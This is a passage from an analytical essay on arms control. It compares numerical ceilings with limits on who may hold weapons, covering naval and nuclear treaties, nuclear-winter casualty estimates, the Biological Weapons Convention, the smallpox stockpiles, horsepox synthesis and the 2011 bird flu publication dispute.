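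Competition moved to the types of ship that the treaty did not limit in number. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could have as many cruisers as it liked. Navies soon built cruisers up to these limits as standard, because no admiral wanted a cruiser weaker than his rivals'. American officers, who could no longer count on new battleships or fortified Pacific bases, also asked for longer-range submarines and more naval aircraft. The treaty let each navy convert two capital ships due for scrapping into large aircraft carriers, and the United States and Japan both did so. Carriers later replaced battleships as the main weapon of the Pacific war. The treaty pushed money and talent towards carriers, though it hardly caused their rise, since it limited them too.

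Diplomats tried to close the gap at Geneva in 1927, but the conference broke down over cruisers. A second conference, in London in 1930, succeeded. The resulting treaty allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, which admirals cared about most. Japanese naval officers who opposed the treaties were furious. Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had forced the London treaty through, was shot weeks later and eventually died of his wounds. In January 1936 Japan, which now demanded equality with the two largest navies, walked out of another conference, and the Washington limits expired at the end of that year.

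The fixed ratio seems to have done more to end the system than the limit on ship size, which applied to everyone equally. Japan had accepted three tons for every five American ones partly because the United States and Britain promised in return not to fortify further bases in the western Pacific. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, by the 1930s naval ratios had become a measure of national status, and governments had come to see warships as a way out of the Depression rather than a waste of money. The treaty also provided for no inspections, and Italy built cruisers well over the limit. Still, the ceiling on battleships lasted 14 years, and it failed when Japan was no longer content with its rank. Inequality is a problem for the NPT too, but a state that leaves the NPT usually still has to make a bomb, whereas Japan left the naval treaties with the world's third-largest fleet and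 the shipyards to enlarge it.

### A limit on the size of explosions

The nuclear equivalent of a limit on gun calibre is a limit on yield, the energy that one weapon releases. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up tests in the atmosphere in 1963. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground tests above 150 kilotons, about 0.3% of the yield of the 1961 explosion.

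Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of testing above the limit. Many seismologists replied that officials had overestimated the Soviet yields because the hard, old rock under the main Soviet test site carries waves better than the rock under Nevada, making the same explosion look larger. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The treaty entered into force two years later, and both sides seem to have kept close to the limit throughout.

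They gave up little by doing so. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 50-megaton bomb destroys about 48 times the area of a 150-kiloton one, although it is 333 times as powerful. Against a buried missile silo, halving a warhead's miss distance helps about as much as raising its yield eightfold. As missiles became more accurate, the military therefore preferred smaller warheads, several of which fit on one missile.

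The treaty also applied only to tests, so both countries could keep large weapons they had already tested. The United States did not dismantle its last nine-megaton bomb until 2011. The yield limit held, but it restricted something neither side wanted much. Lamberth and Scharre find that, throughout its history, arms control has most often succeeded with weapons that were not especially valuable.

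### Launchers, warheads and missile defences

SALT I, the result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, set the first ceiling on the size of nuclear forces in 1972. It froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes for long-range missiles) for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. Lamberth and Scharre note that the parties relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. They could use satellite images to count silos, but not the warheads on each missile.

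In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. During the 1970s the number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number about tripled, although the number of launchers was frozen for much of that time. As with the cruisers, governments competed in what the limits did not cover. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the freeze, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what multiple warheads would lead to.

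Multiple warheads also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker would need 200 missiles but has only 100. If every missile carries ten, it can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and have 80 left. In the simple model, the freeze on launchers let both h, the harm a war could do, and p, the chance of one, go up. The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

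The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty accompanied the 1972 freeze and limited missile defences. Each side could protect two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. The reasoning was that if one country could shoot down incoming warheads, the other would build more of them to get through, so limiting offensive weapons also required limiting defences.

The ABM Treaty held for 30 years. The United States left it in 2002, saying it needed protection from states such as North Korea and Iran, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. The spread of missiles and nuclear technology to new countries had helped to undo a ceiling between the United States and Russia. The ABM Treaty allowed either side to leave if it cited extraordinary events, as the NPT does. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed withdrawal clauses in these and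 other treaties, including the Washington treaty. None of the treaties named conditions under which the whole agreement would have done its job and could end, so the usual way out was for a member to decide that the treaty no longer suited it.

START I, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to make the superpowers cut their long-range arsenals. It limited each to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, under its own counting rules, and allowed on-site inspections. New START lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. Both countries said they had met its limits by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Association's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States declared 1,419 deployed warheads in March 2023.

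Verification broke down before the numerical limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). According to the Federation of American Scientists, an American report for 2024 said that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it at times. An excess that small would not have mattered militarily.

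But New START covered only part of each arsenal. It counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry, and did not count weapons in storage or short-range weapons, of which Russia has about 1,800. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated estimate, puts the total available to the armed forces at about 4,400 warheads for Russia and about 3,700 for the United States, each more than twice the treaty's ceiling.

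### What has replaced New START

No binding limit has replaced New START. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Trump called the idea good but his government never formally answered. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. RFE/RL reported that an American official denied the two countries had any such understanding. As far as the public record shows, the size of each arsenal now depends on that country's restraint, and nobody inspects the weapons.

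The United States wants a new treaty that includes China. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). President Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it joins any talks, which may be a small opening. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He proposed that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

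A ceiling for three countries is harder to design than one for two. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on matching the United States, both demands can be met only if China has no nuclear arsenal. Either China would have to accept a lower rank, as Japan did in 1922, or one of the other two would have to accept that a coalition could outnumber it.

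### Seventy thousand warheads to twelve thousand

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83%. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of this reduction happened in the 1990s. Much of that decade's reduction resulted more from the end of the Cold War than from any ceiling, though officials often credit arms control treaties for the overall fall. In autumn 1991, for example, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons that no treaty covered. START I took effect only in 1994. It probably made the cuts easier to trust and harder to reverse, but the governments already wanted smaller arsenals.

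The total still falls a little each year because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use has started to rise. It stood at about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than the estimate for a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*. The country estimates are:

| State | Warheads available for use |
|---|---|
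| Russia | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 290 |
| Britain | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

China's nuclear arsenal is growing faster than any other. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will be only about a quarter the size of either of the two largest, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

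### Does harm level off?

Whether any of these ceilings made the world much safer depends on how harm grows with the size of a war. Xia and colleagues also modelled four wars between the smallest and largest ones described earlier. They put soot from burning cities into a climate model, fed the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries, and compared the remaining food with what people need. They assumed that international trade in food stops, and counted as dead everyone who could not be fed by the end of the second year. The first five rows below show wars between India and Pakistan, and the last shows a war between the United States and Russia.

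| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | Famine deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

In the smallest war, the world's crops yield about 7% fewer calories on average over the first five years. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the loss reaches about 50%, and after the American–Russian war it is around 90% in the third and fourth years.

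The harm per weapon rises at first and then falls. Each of the first 100 small weapons would cause about 2.6 million famine deaths, and each of the next 150 about 4.5 million, presumably because the world can absorb a small loss of food much better than a large one. Between 500 and 4,400 weapons, each additional one would cause about 0.7 million. Above that, further weapons would add few deaths, because most people would already be dead. On these estimates, most of the warheads removed in the reduction from 70,000 to 12,000 would have done little further damage in a war that had already killed most people.

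New START had the same limitation, because two arsenals of 1,550 counted warheads are still enough for a war far larger than the 500-weapon case. A ceiling would have to be in the hundreds of warheads to prevent most of the deaths.

These figures depend heavily on how much soot rises too high for rain to wash it out. Reisner and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks. Robock and others replied that the simulation used a thinly built suburb with too little to burn, and that it stopped too early. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the result depended on how much fuel the target area holds.

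Real fires provide evidence for both sides. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low, contrary to some predictions, whereas smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere and rose further as the sun heated it, much as the famine models assume. Neither case involved a burning modern city, whose smoke might behave differently. The models probably also overestimate deaths by assuming that trade stops and farmers do not adapt, although they leave out some ways a war could disrupt farming, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

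If the estimates are right, though, cutting American and Russian forces so that a war between them would use 500 weapons instead of 4,400 would save about three billion lives in such a war. Preventing two new rivals from building a combined 100 small weapons would save about 280 million lives in a war between them. Prevention would then be worth as much as the cut only if a war between the new rivals were about 11 times as likely as one between the United States and Russia.

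If there is no famine and only direct deaths count, the ratio is still about seven, so the case for a low ceiling on the largest arsenals doesn't depend entirely on nuclear winter. Direct deaths level off in the Pentagon's old estimates because those covered only one country, whereas a larger war would strike more. But it is hard to say that a new pair of nuclear states is less than 11 times as likely to fight as the United States and Russia, which have avoided nuclear war for more than 70 years. New rivals might have short borders, vulnerable weapons and poor warning systems. Access limits also have a practical advantage, because governments have achieved them, while nobody has come close to a ceiling of 500.

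Estimated famine deaths rise most steeply between about 100 and a few hundred warheads. India and Pakistan together have 360, more than enough for the 250-weapon war scenarios, and North Korea is trying to enlarge its arsenal quickly. No treaty has capped an arsenal of this size. The famine estimates suggest that such a cap would save more lives per warhead than any limit the superpowers have agreed to.

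### Must the armed states cut first?

The comparison so far treats the two kinds of limit as alternatives. Many diplomats think that the access limit depends on the ceiling. Article VI of the NPT obliges members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. According to the linkage argument, the other members will not keep abstaining, or helping to make others abstain, unless the armed states deliver on this. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called the failed 2026 review conference a blow to the "grand bargain" at the heart of the treaty, in SIPRI's account. Before that conference Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, argued that a joint promise to observe some of New START's terms and resume talks could ease pressure from non-nuclear states, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens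 next?*

In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (International Security, 2012), Knopf examined several ways that disarmament by nuclear powers could help prevent proliferation. A government that thinks those powers have broken their promise to disarm may stop keeping its own promise. Other states may want nuclear weapons for prestige if great powers treat them as essential, and cuts would weaken that impression. In a country debating whether to build the bomb, opponents can point to disarmament elsewhere. Governments that would never build a weapon may become more willing to accept tougher inspections or join in sanctions. Knopf judged the link plausible but modest, and thought other motives usually mattered more.

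Sceptics reply that states base their decisions about nuclear weapons on their own security. North Korea and Iran have feared American conventional forces at least as much as American warheads, and cutting warheads does not reduce the conventional threat. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, while the superpowers' arsenals were shrinking. In *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and other states' pursuit of the bomb, their exports of sensitive technology, or their votes on proliferation in the Security Council.

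This is decent evidence against a strong, direct link. It is weaker evidence against Knopf's version, because the American arsenal has never fallen to a level that could be called disarmament, and because many other things changed along with one country's warhead count over 60 years. During the same years of cuts, South Africa gave up its bombs and Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT.

The indirect link has better support. In 1995 the NPT's members agreed to make it permanent as part of a package in which the nuclear states promised, among other things, to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further NPT obligations until the nuclear states made progress on disarmament, and it has still not adopted the additional protocol on inspections. Its government may have had other reasons, such as protecting its centrifuge designs,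 and used Article VI as an excuse. Even so, stricter inspections are harder to win if other governments accept that excuse as fair.

States that are unhappy about the neglect of Article VI have so far mostly protested rather than built bombs. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which no nuclear state has joined. Their response suggests that ignoring Article VI mainly reduces cooperation on inspections and sanctions. The access limit can probably survive that for some time, though states would be less able to deal with a hard case such as Iran.

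### Allies under protection

A ceiling that requires deep cuts could also encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, which it was supposed to help prevent. An ally that relies on an American guarantee may doubt it if the American arsenal becomes much smaller, particularly if a hostile neighbour keeps a large one, and may then seek its own weapons.

The record so far gives little support to the worry that cuts to the American arsenal would lead allies to build their own bombs. The American stockpile has fallen by nearly 90% since its peak of about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and no ally under American protection has built a bomb in that time. In 1991 the United States removed its last nuclear weapons from South Korea, which remained in the NPT. But these reductions left thousands of warheads, so they are only weak evidence of how allies would respond to a cut to a few hundred.

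Several allies are uneasy now, although the American arsenal has been fairly stable. Polls in South Korea regularly find that around 70% of people favour their country having its own nuclear weapons. Germany and other European countries want to supplement American protection with French and British weapons, and in March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads, SIPRI reports. These countries seem to doubt that an American president would fight for them, which doesn't depend much on how many warheads he has.

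The two links can operate at the same time because they affect different states. The same cut might make Brazil more cooperative and South Korea more nervous. A negotiated ceiling that also lowered Russian and Chinese forces would worry U.S. allies less than a cut by the United States alone, because it would reduce the threat they face as well as the protection they receive.

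## Biological weapons and the smallpox stocks

Governments have agreed to eliminate biological weapons, which they have never done for nuclear weapons. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972. Part of the American reasoning was about who else might acquire such weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that they added little to the security of a country that already had nuclear weapons, while American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By this reasoning, the United States should limit its own capability because it could not control who would learn from its work.

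### A ban without inspectors

Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. They also promise not to help anyone else do so. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of such weapons in war. The BWC has 189 parties. Like the NPT, it lets a member leave by citing extraordinary events, though Finke notes that no member has left.

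The allowance for peaceful purposes is unavoidable, because vaccine makers and hospital laboratories have to grow dangerous microbes. But it means that whether a tank of anthrax bacteria is legal depends on what its owner intends. The accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on fails with bacteria, because a single missing vial can be grown into a large stock.

The BWC has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Members spent six years negotiating a protocol with declarations and laboratory visits, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. Members send each other yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. According to CBW Events (2025), they had filed a record 117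 reports for 2025, but more than a third of members had sent none.

In 2022 a review conference put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group. By the end of the group's ninth session, on 21 August 2026, officials counted 93.5% of its draft text as settled or nearly so, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the passages on verification mostly list what future talks should cover, so even complete success at the last session, due in December 2026, would not bring inspections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates are privately wondering whether a different forum would be better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice.

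### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, put the programme's workforce at about 60,000. The programme's agents included anthrax, plague, tularaemia, Marburg virus and smallpox, and Alibek said the military kept about 20 tons of smallpox. Nobody outside Russia has been able to check these figures fully, because the military laboratories have never admitted foreign inspectors.

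In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but Meselson and several other Western scientists found the official account plausible, and outsiders could not visit to check. Meselson led a team there in 1992. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), mapped where the victims had been at the time and showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was to blame.

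The programme stayed hidden for so long partly because a weapons plant and a vaccine plant use much the same equipment and look alike from a satellite. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed it after defecting to Britain in 1989, and Alibek confirmed and added to his account. According to Alibek, Soviet officials for their part assumed that the Americans had secretly kept their own programme. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to show that it had stopped.

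These accusations have never ended. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, while Russia accuses the United States of weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, as Finke recounts. Russia took its charge to the Security Council in 2022, and only China voted with it.

CBW Events (2026) nevertheless counts the BWC as an underlying success, because biological weapons did not become widespread in the way many people had feared. That is true, and the treaty probably helped by making such weapons disreputable. But most armies had little use for them, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The treaty's limit, like the limit on the yield of nuclear tests, held among governments that did not much want to exceed it, but it did not stop the one government that wanted a large arsenal.

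### Export lists, laws and background checks

Governments have added several access limits to the ban. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made with materials from Western companies against Iran. It took up biological goods in the early 1990s. Its 42 member countries and the European Union agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, such as fermenters above a certain size, and each member requires a licence to export them. The group is not based on a treaty. Iran and other critics complain that it contradicts Article X of the BWC, which promises members the fullest possible exchange in biology for peaceful purposes. CBW Events reports that delegates at the August 2026 session were still negotiating a passage on transfer restrictions. The complaint resembles the one about the nuclear club, although the BWC itself gives no country special status.

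UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 after the exposure of Khan's nuclear network, requires every country, including those outside the treaties, to outlaw efforts by non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also control the materials for these weapons. A committee collects reports on what governments have done, but it can't carry out inspections, and many countries' laws remain incomplete.

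The United States probably has the strictest national rules. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, for false claims he made when ordering. Congress then required laboratories to register before sending or receiving pathogens on an official list. After 2001 it extended the rules to anyone who possesses a listed pathogen and required FBI background checks for everyone with access.

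### A wealthy cult and a government scientist

Two attacks help show whom such rules need to stop. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult led by Shoko Asahara, had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and, by most estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of their Tokyo building. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

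For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult. They and scientists who later examined samples reported that the cult used a harmless anthrax strain meant for animal vaccines, prepared it poorly and could not spread it effectively. Asahara, the cult's leader, had also given the work to a trusted follower rather than the best-qualified one, and secrecy made it hard to get outside help. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, killing 13 people in its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

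In the simple model, Aum's p was close to 1, but the group never became a holder. It failed because it lacked a virulent strain and practical skill, not because an export list or background check stopped it. Anything that supplied the strain and the skill would have immediately added an extremely dangerous holder. This supports the premise that spread to non-state actors is especially dangerous. It also suggests that a group with money and a few science degrees can do less in biology than people tend to assume, at least without an experienced specialist.

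In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

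The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence linking the spores in the letters to a flask that Ivins was responsible for. In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewed the science and found the evidence consistent with that origin, but judged that science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The Justice Department replied that its case also rested on other evidence, such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory. Some of his colleagues never believed he did it. The review did not determine who sent the letters, but it gave no reason to think the sender was an amateur.

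If the FBI was right, an access limit would have had to exclude a man whose job was to handle anthrax for the government. The American response did little to reduce the number of such people. Spending on biodefence rose sharply, and within a decade more than 10,000 people had official approval to work with listed pathogens. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using that access for an attack, there would be about one attack a century. If the chance were ten times higher, there would be about one a decade. Background checks presumably lower that chance, but hiring more people for defensive research raises the number who have access. Two attacks are too few to estimate either figure. They do suggest that vetting a scientist and keeping skills from a cult are separate problems, and that a list of approved people helps mainly with the second.

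### Smallpox: from 75 laboratories to two

Anthrax does not normally pass from one person to another, which limited the harm either attacker could have caused. Smallpox does spread between people, and it killed an estimated 300 million in the 20th century (Inglesby, 2018, *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*). A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) ended its natural spread. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

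The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, who fell ill in August 1978. She caught the virus from a smallpox laboratory one floor below where she worked. About 75 laboratories held the virus in the mid-1970s. WHO urged them to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only two collections officially remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved it to Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia.

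The rules on live smallpox virus are the purest access limit in biology. Scientists need a WHO committee's permission to work with the virus, and can do so only at the two sites that hold it. Inglesby notes that no other pathogen has such restrictive global oversight. International teams inspect both sites every two years. WHO (2026) reports that in spring 2026 inspectors found nothing in Atlanta that required immediate correction.

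But the limit depended on choosing the right holders, and one of the two chosen was the Soviet Union. Vector belonged to Biopreparat, and Alibek wrote that its scientists had worked on smallpox as a weapon. Other countries gave up their samples for safety, which reduced the danger of accidents in dozens of laboratories, but the virus remained with a government that was preparing to use it in war.

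The official count of holders was also wrong. In June 2014, staff at a US government facility found 16 decades-old vials that were labelled as smallpox or might contain it. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that six held live virus, including one previously unknown strain. Inspections of the two official sites could not have found these vials, and nobody knows whether others exist. A forgotten vial is less dangerous than a working weapons laboratory because its owner cannot plan to use it, but it can still break or be stolen.

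### Destroy the virus or keep it?

Destroying the two official collections would replace the limit on who may hold the virus with a ceiling of zero for everyone. WHO first planned to do so in 1993 but postponed it under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reported that an expert committee then unanimously advised that the risk of an outbreak or an attack outweighed the stocks' scientific value. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, scheduled the destruction for June 1999.

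When that date arrived, the Assembly allowed the virus to be kept until 2002 at the latest (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2001). In 2002 it authorised further retention, which it still called "temporary", because research was unfinished (World Health Assembly, *Smallpox eradication*, 2002). In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted five more years, while Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed. After two days of heated debate they settled on three years, according to KFF. Those years also passed without a decision to destroy the virus. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping it, with another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO's 2025 progress report describes this in weaker terms, saying that members noted the benefits of the research and wanted it to continue.

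The argument for destroying the stocks is that the laboratories holding them could then no longer release the virus. If each holder had the illustrative 0.1% chance per year of an accidental or deliberate release, the two repositories would have had about a 6% chance of at least one release between 1993 and 2026. The true chance may be much lower, but even a tenth of that would be a large risk to accept for a disease to which almost nobody is now immune. *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, points out that inspectors keep finding things to improve at both sites. In 2019 a gas explosion started a fire in a building at Vector, though officials said that no pathogens were in the affected area.

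Supporters of keeping the stocks argue that an outbreak could start elsewhere, such as from an undeclared stock, and that scientists need live virus to prepare for it. Their strongest evidence is tecovirimat, which in 2018 became the first drug approved against smallpox. When WHO's advisory committee met in September 2018, most members thought vaccine development no longer needed live virus beyond studies already approved, and they disagreed about whether diagnostic tests did. Most still wanted it for developing antiviral drugs, especially a second one that works differently from tecovirimat. A second drug is a sensible aim because a virus can become resistant to one, but without an agreed end point, the search for better drugs could justify keeping the stocks indefinitely.

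More recently, the argument for keeping the virus has relied on mpox, a related disease that spread worldwide in 2022. Smallpox vaccines helped against mpox. But at a WHO board meeting in January 2024, Switzerland asked to discuss the smallpox stocks separately from mpox because the two raise different questions, according to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024). Mpox is a reason to study this family of viruses, but only a weak reason to keep live smallpox. Two trials later that year also found that the smallpox drug tecovirimat did not speed recovery from mpox.

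Countries' positions also correspond to whether they hold the virus. At the same meeting, the United States said that it would destroy the stocks only when the world was ready for an outbreak, and Russia wanted more research with live virus. Thailand wanted the stocks destroyed and proposed that, until then, the countries that wanted to keep them should pay for cheap vaccines and drugs for developing countries. This proposal addresses an unfairness, since an escape would endanger everyone, but the countries with the laboratories would probably get treatment first.

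### Horsepox and the value of guarding a vial

Both sides in this dispute assumed that the existing samples were the main way to get smallpox. In March 2017 the American company Tonix announced that David Evans of the University of Alberta had made horsepox, a related virus that does not infect people, without starting from a natural sample. His team had ordered the genetic material by mail and reportedly spent $100,000, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020). The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz warned in *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) that the work brought the return of smallpox a step closer.

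Inglesby objected that synthesis offers a way around the restrictions on the two repositories, and that publishing the work increased a global risk for little benefit. Evans wanted to make a safer vaccine, but the CDC later said it would have shared its horsepox sample. Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, yet the committee heard of the project only after he had finished. His university had approved the work, but its biosafety officers were checking whether it could hurt anyone near the laboratory. The larger danger lay in what others might learn from the paper, and no one was clearly responsible for assessing that danger.

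Noyce and Evans replied in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They largely accepted that synthesis compromises security that relies on keeping virus stocks in locked freezers, and argued that governments should control the products of synthesis instead, as Canada does by making possession of smallpox a crime. WHO's rules prohibit attempts to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and forbid any laboratory outside the two repositories to hold more than 20% of the smallpox genome. Noyce and Evans also stressed that synthesis takes advanced training and facilities that few people have. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* (2017), DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall agreed that synthesis would remain hard even after publication, which rules out some kinds of attacker. That fits Aum's failure, but it is less reassuring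 about a trained insider, and difficult techniques usually get easier.

The possibility of synthesising smallpox weakens both sides' arguments about the stocks. Destroying them would no longer make the virus impossible to obtain, so it would improve safety less than it would have in 1993. Less would also be lost, because a well-equipped government could recreate the virus if research ever required it. The main remaining reason to destroy the stocks is the risk of an accident or theft at the two sites, while the remaining reason to keep them is to have drugs ready sooner.

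Synthesis shifts the practical limit on access from the stored virus stocks to the companies that make DNA, many of which screen their orders, and to the small number of people with the necessary skill. It also makes reducing h more valuable, because vaccines work regardless of who releases the virus. In 2019 WHO estimated that there were 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine worldwide, enough for less than a tenth of the population. WHO plans to vaccinate patients' contacts and first responders rather than everyone, which is how the original campaign eliminated the disease in many places. This could be enough for a single outbreak that doctors notice early, but simultaneous releases in several large cities would be much harder to contain.

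## Pathogen research, synthetic DNA and mirror bacteria

As the horsepox dispute showed, a published method can help someone make a dangerous organism even if every existing sample stays locked up. Scientists who expect a result to be dangerous can share it only with people they trust, which is an access limit, or decide not to produce it, which is a ceiling. In 2011 an American advisory board tried and failed to restrict the details of two influenza experiments, and the researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for a year.

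### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for.

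The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the papers submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. At the time there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission because of possible misuse, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that board members deliberated for more than five weeks, in hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with scientists who needed them.

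The advice was not binding, and officials were still working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the details, according to a government statement reproduced in a National Academies timeline. Those people were hard to identify. H5N1 was circulating in poultry in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, so laboratories there would have needed the list of mutations more than most American ones. If enough people had received the list for it to be useful, it might not have stayed secret.

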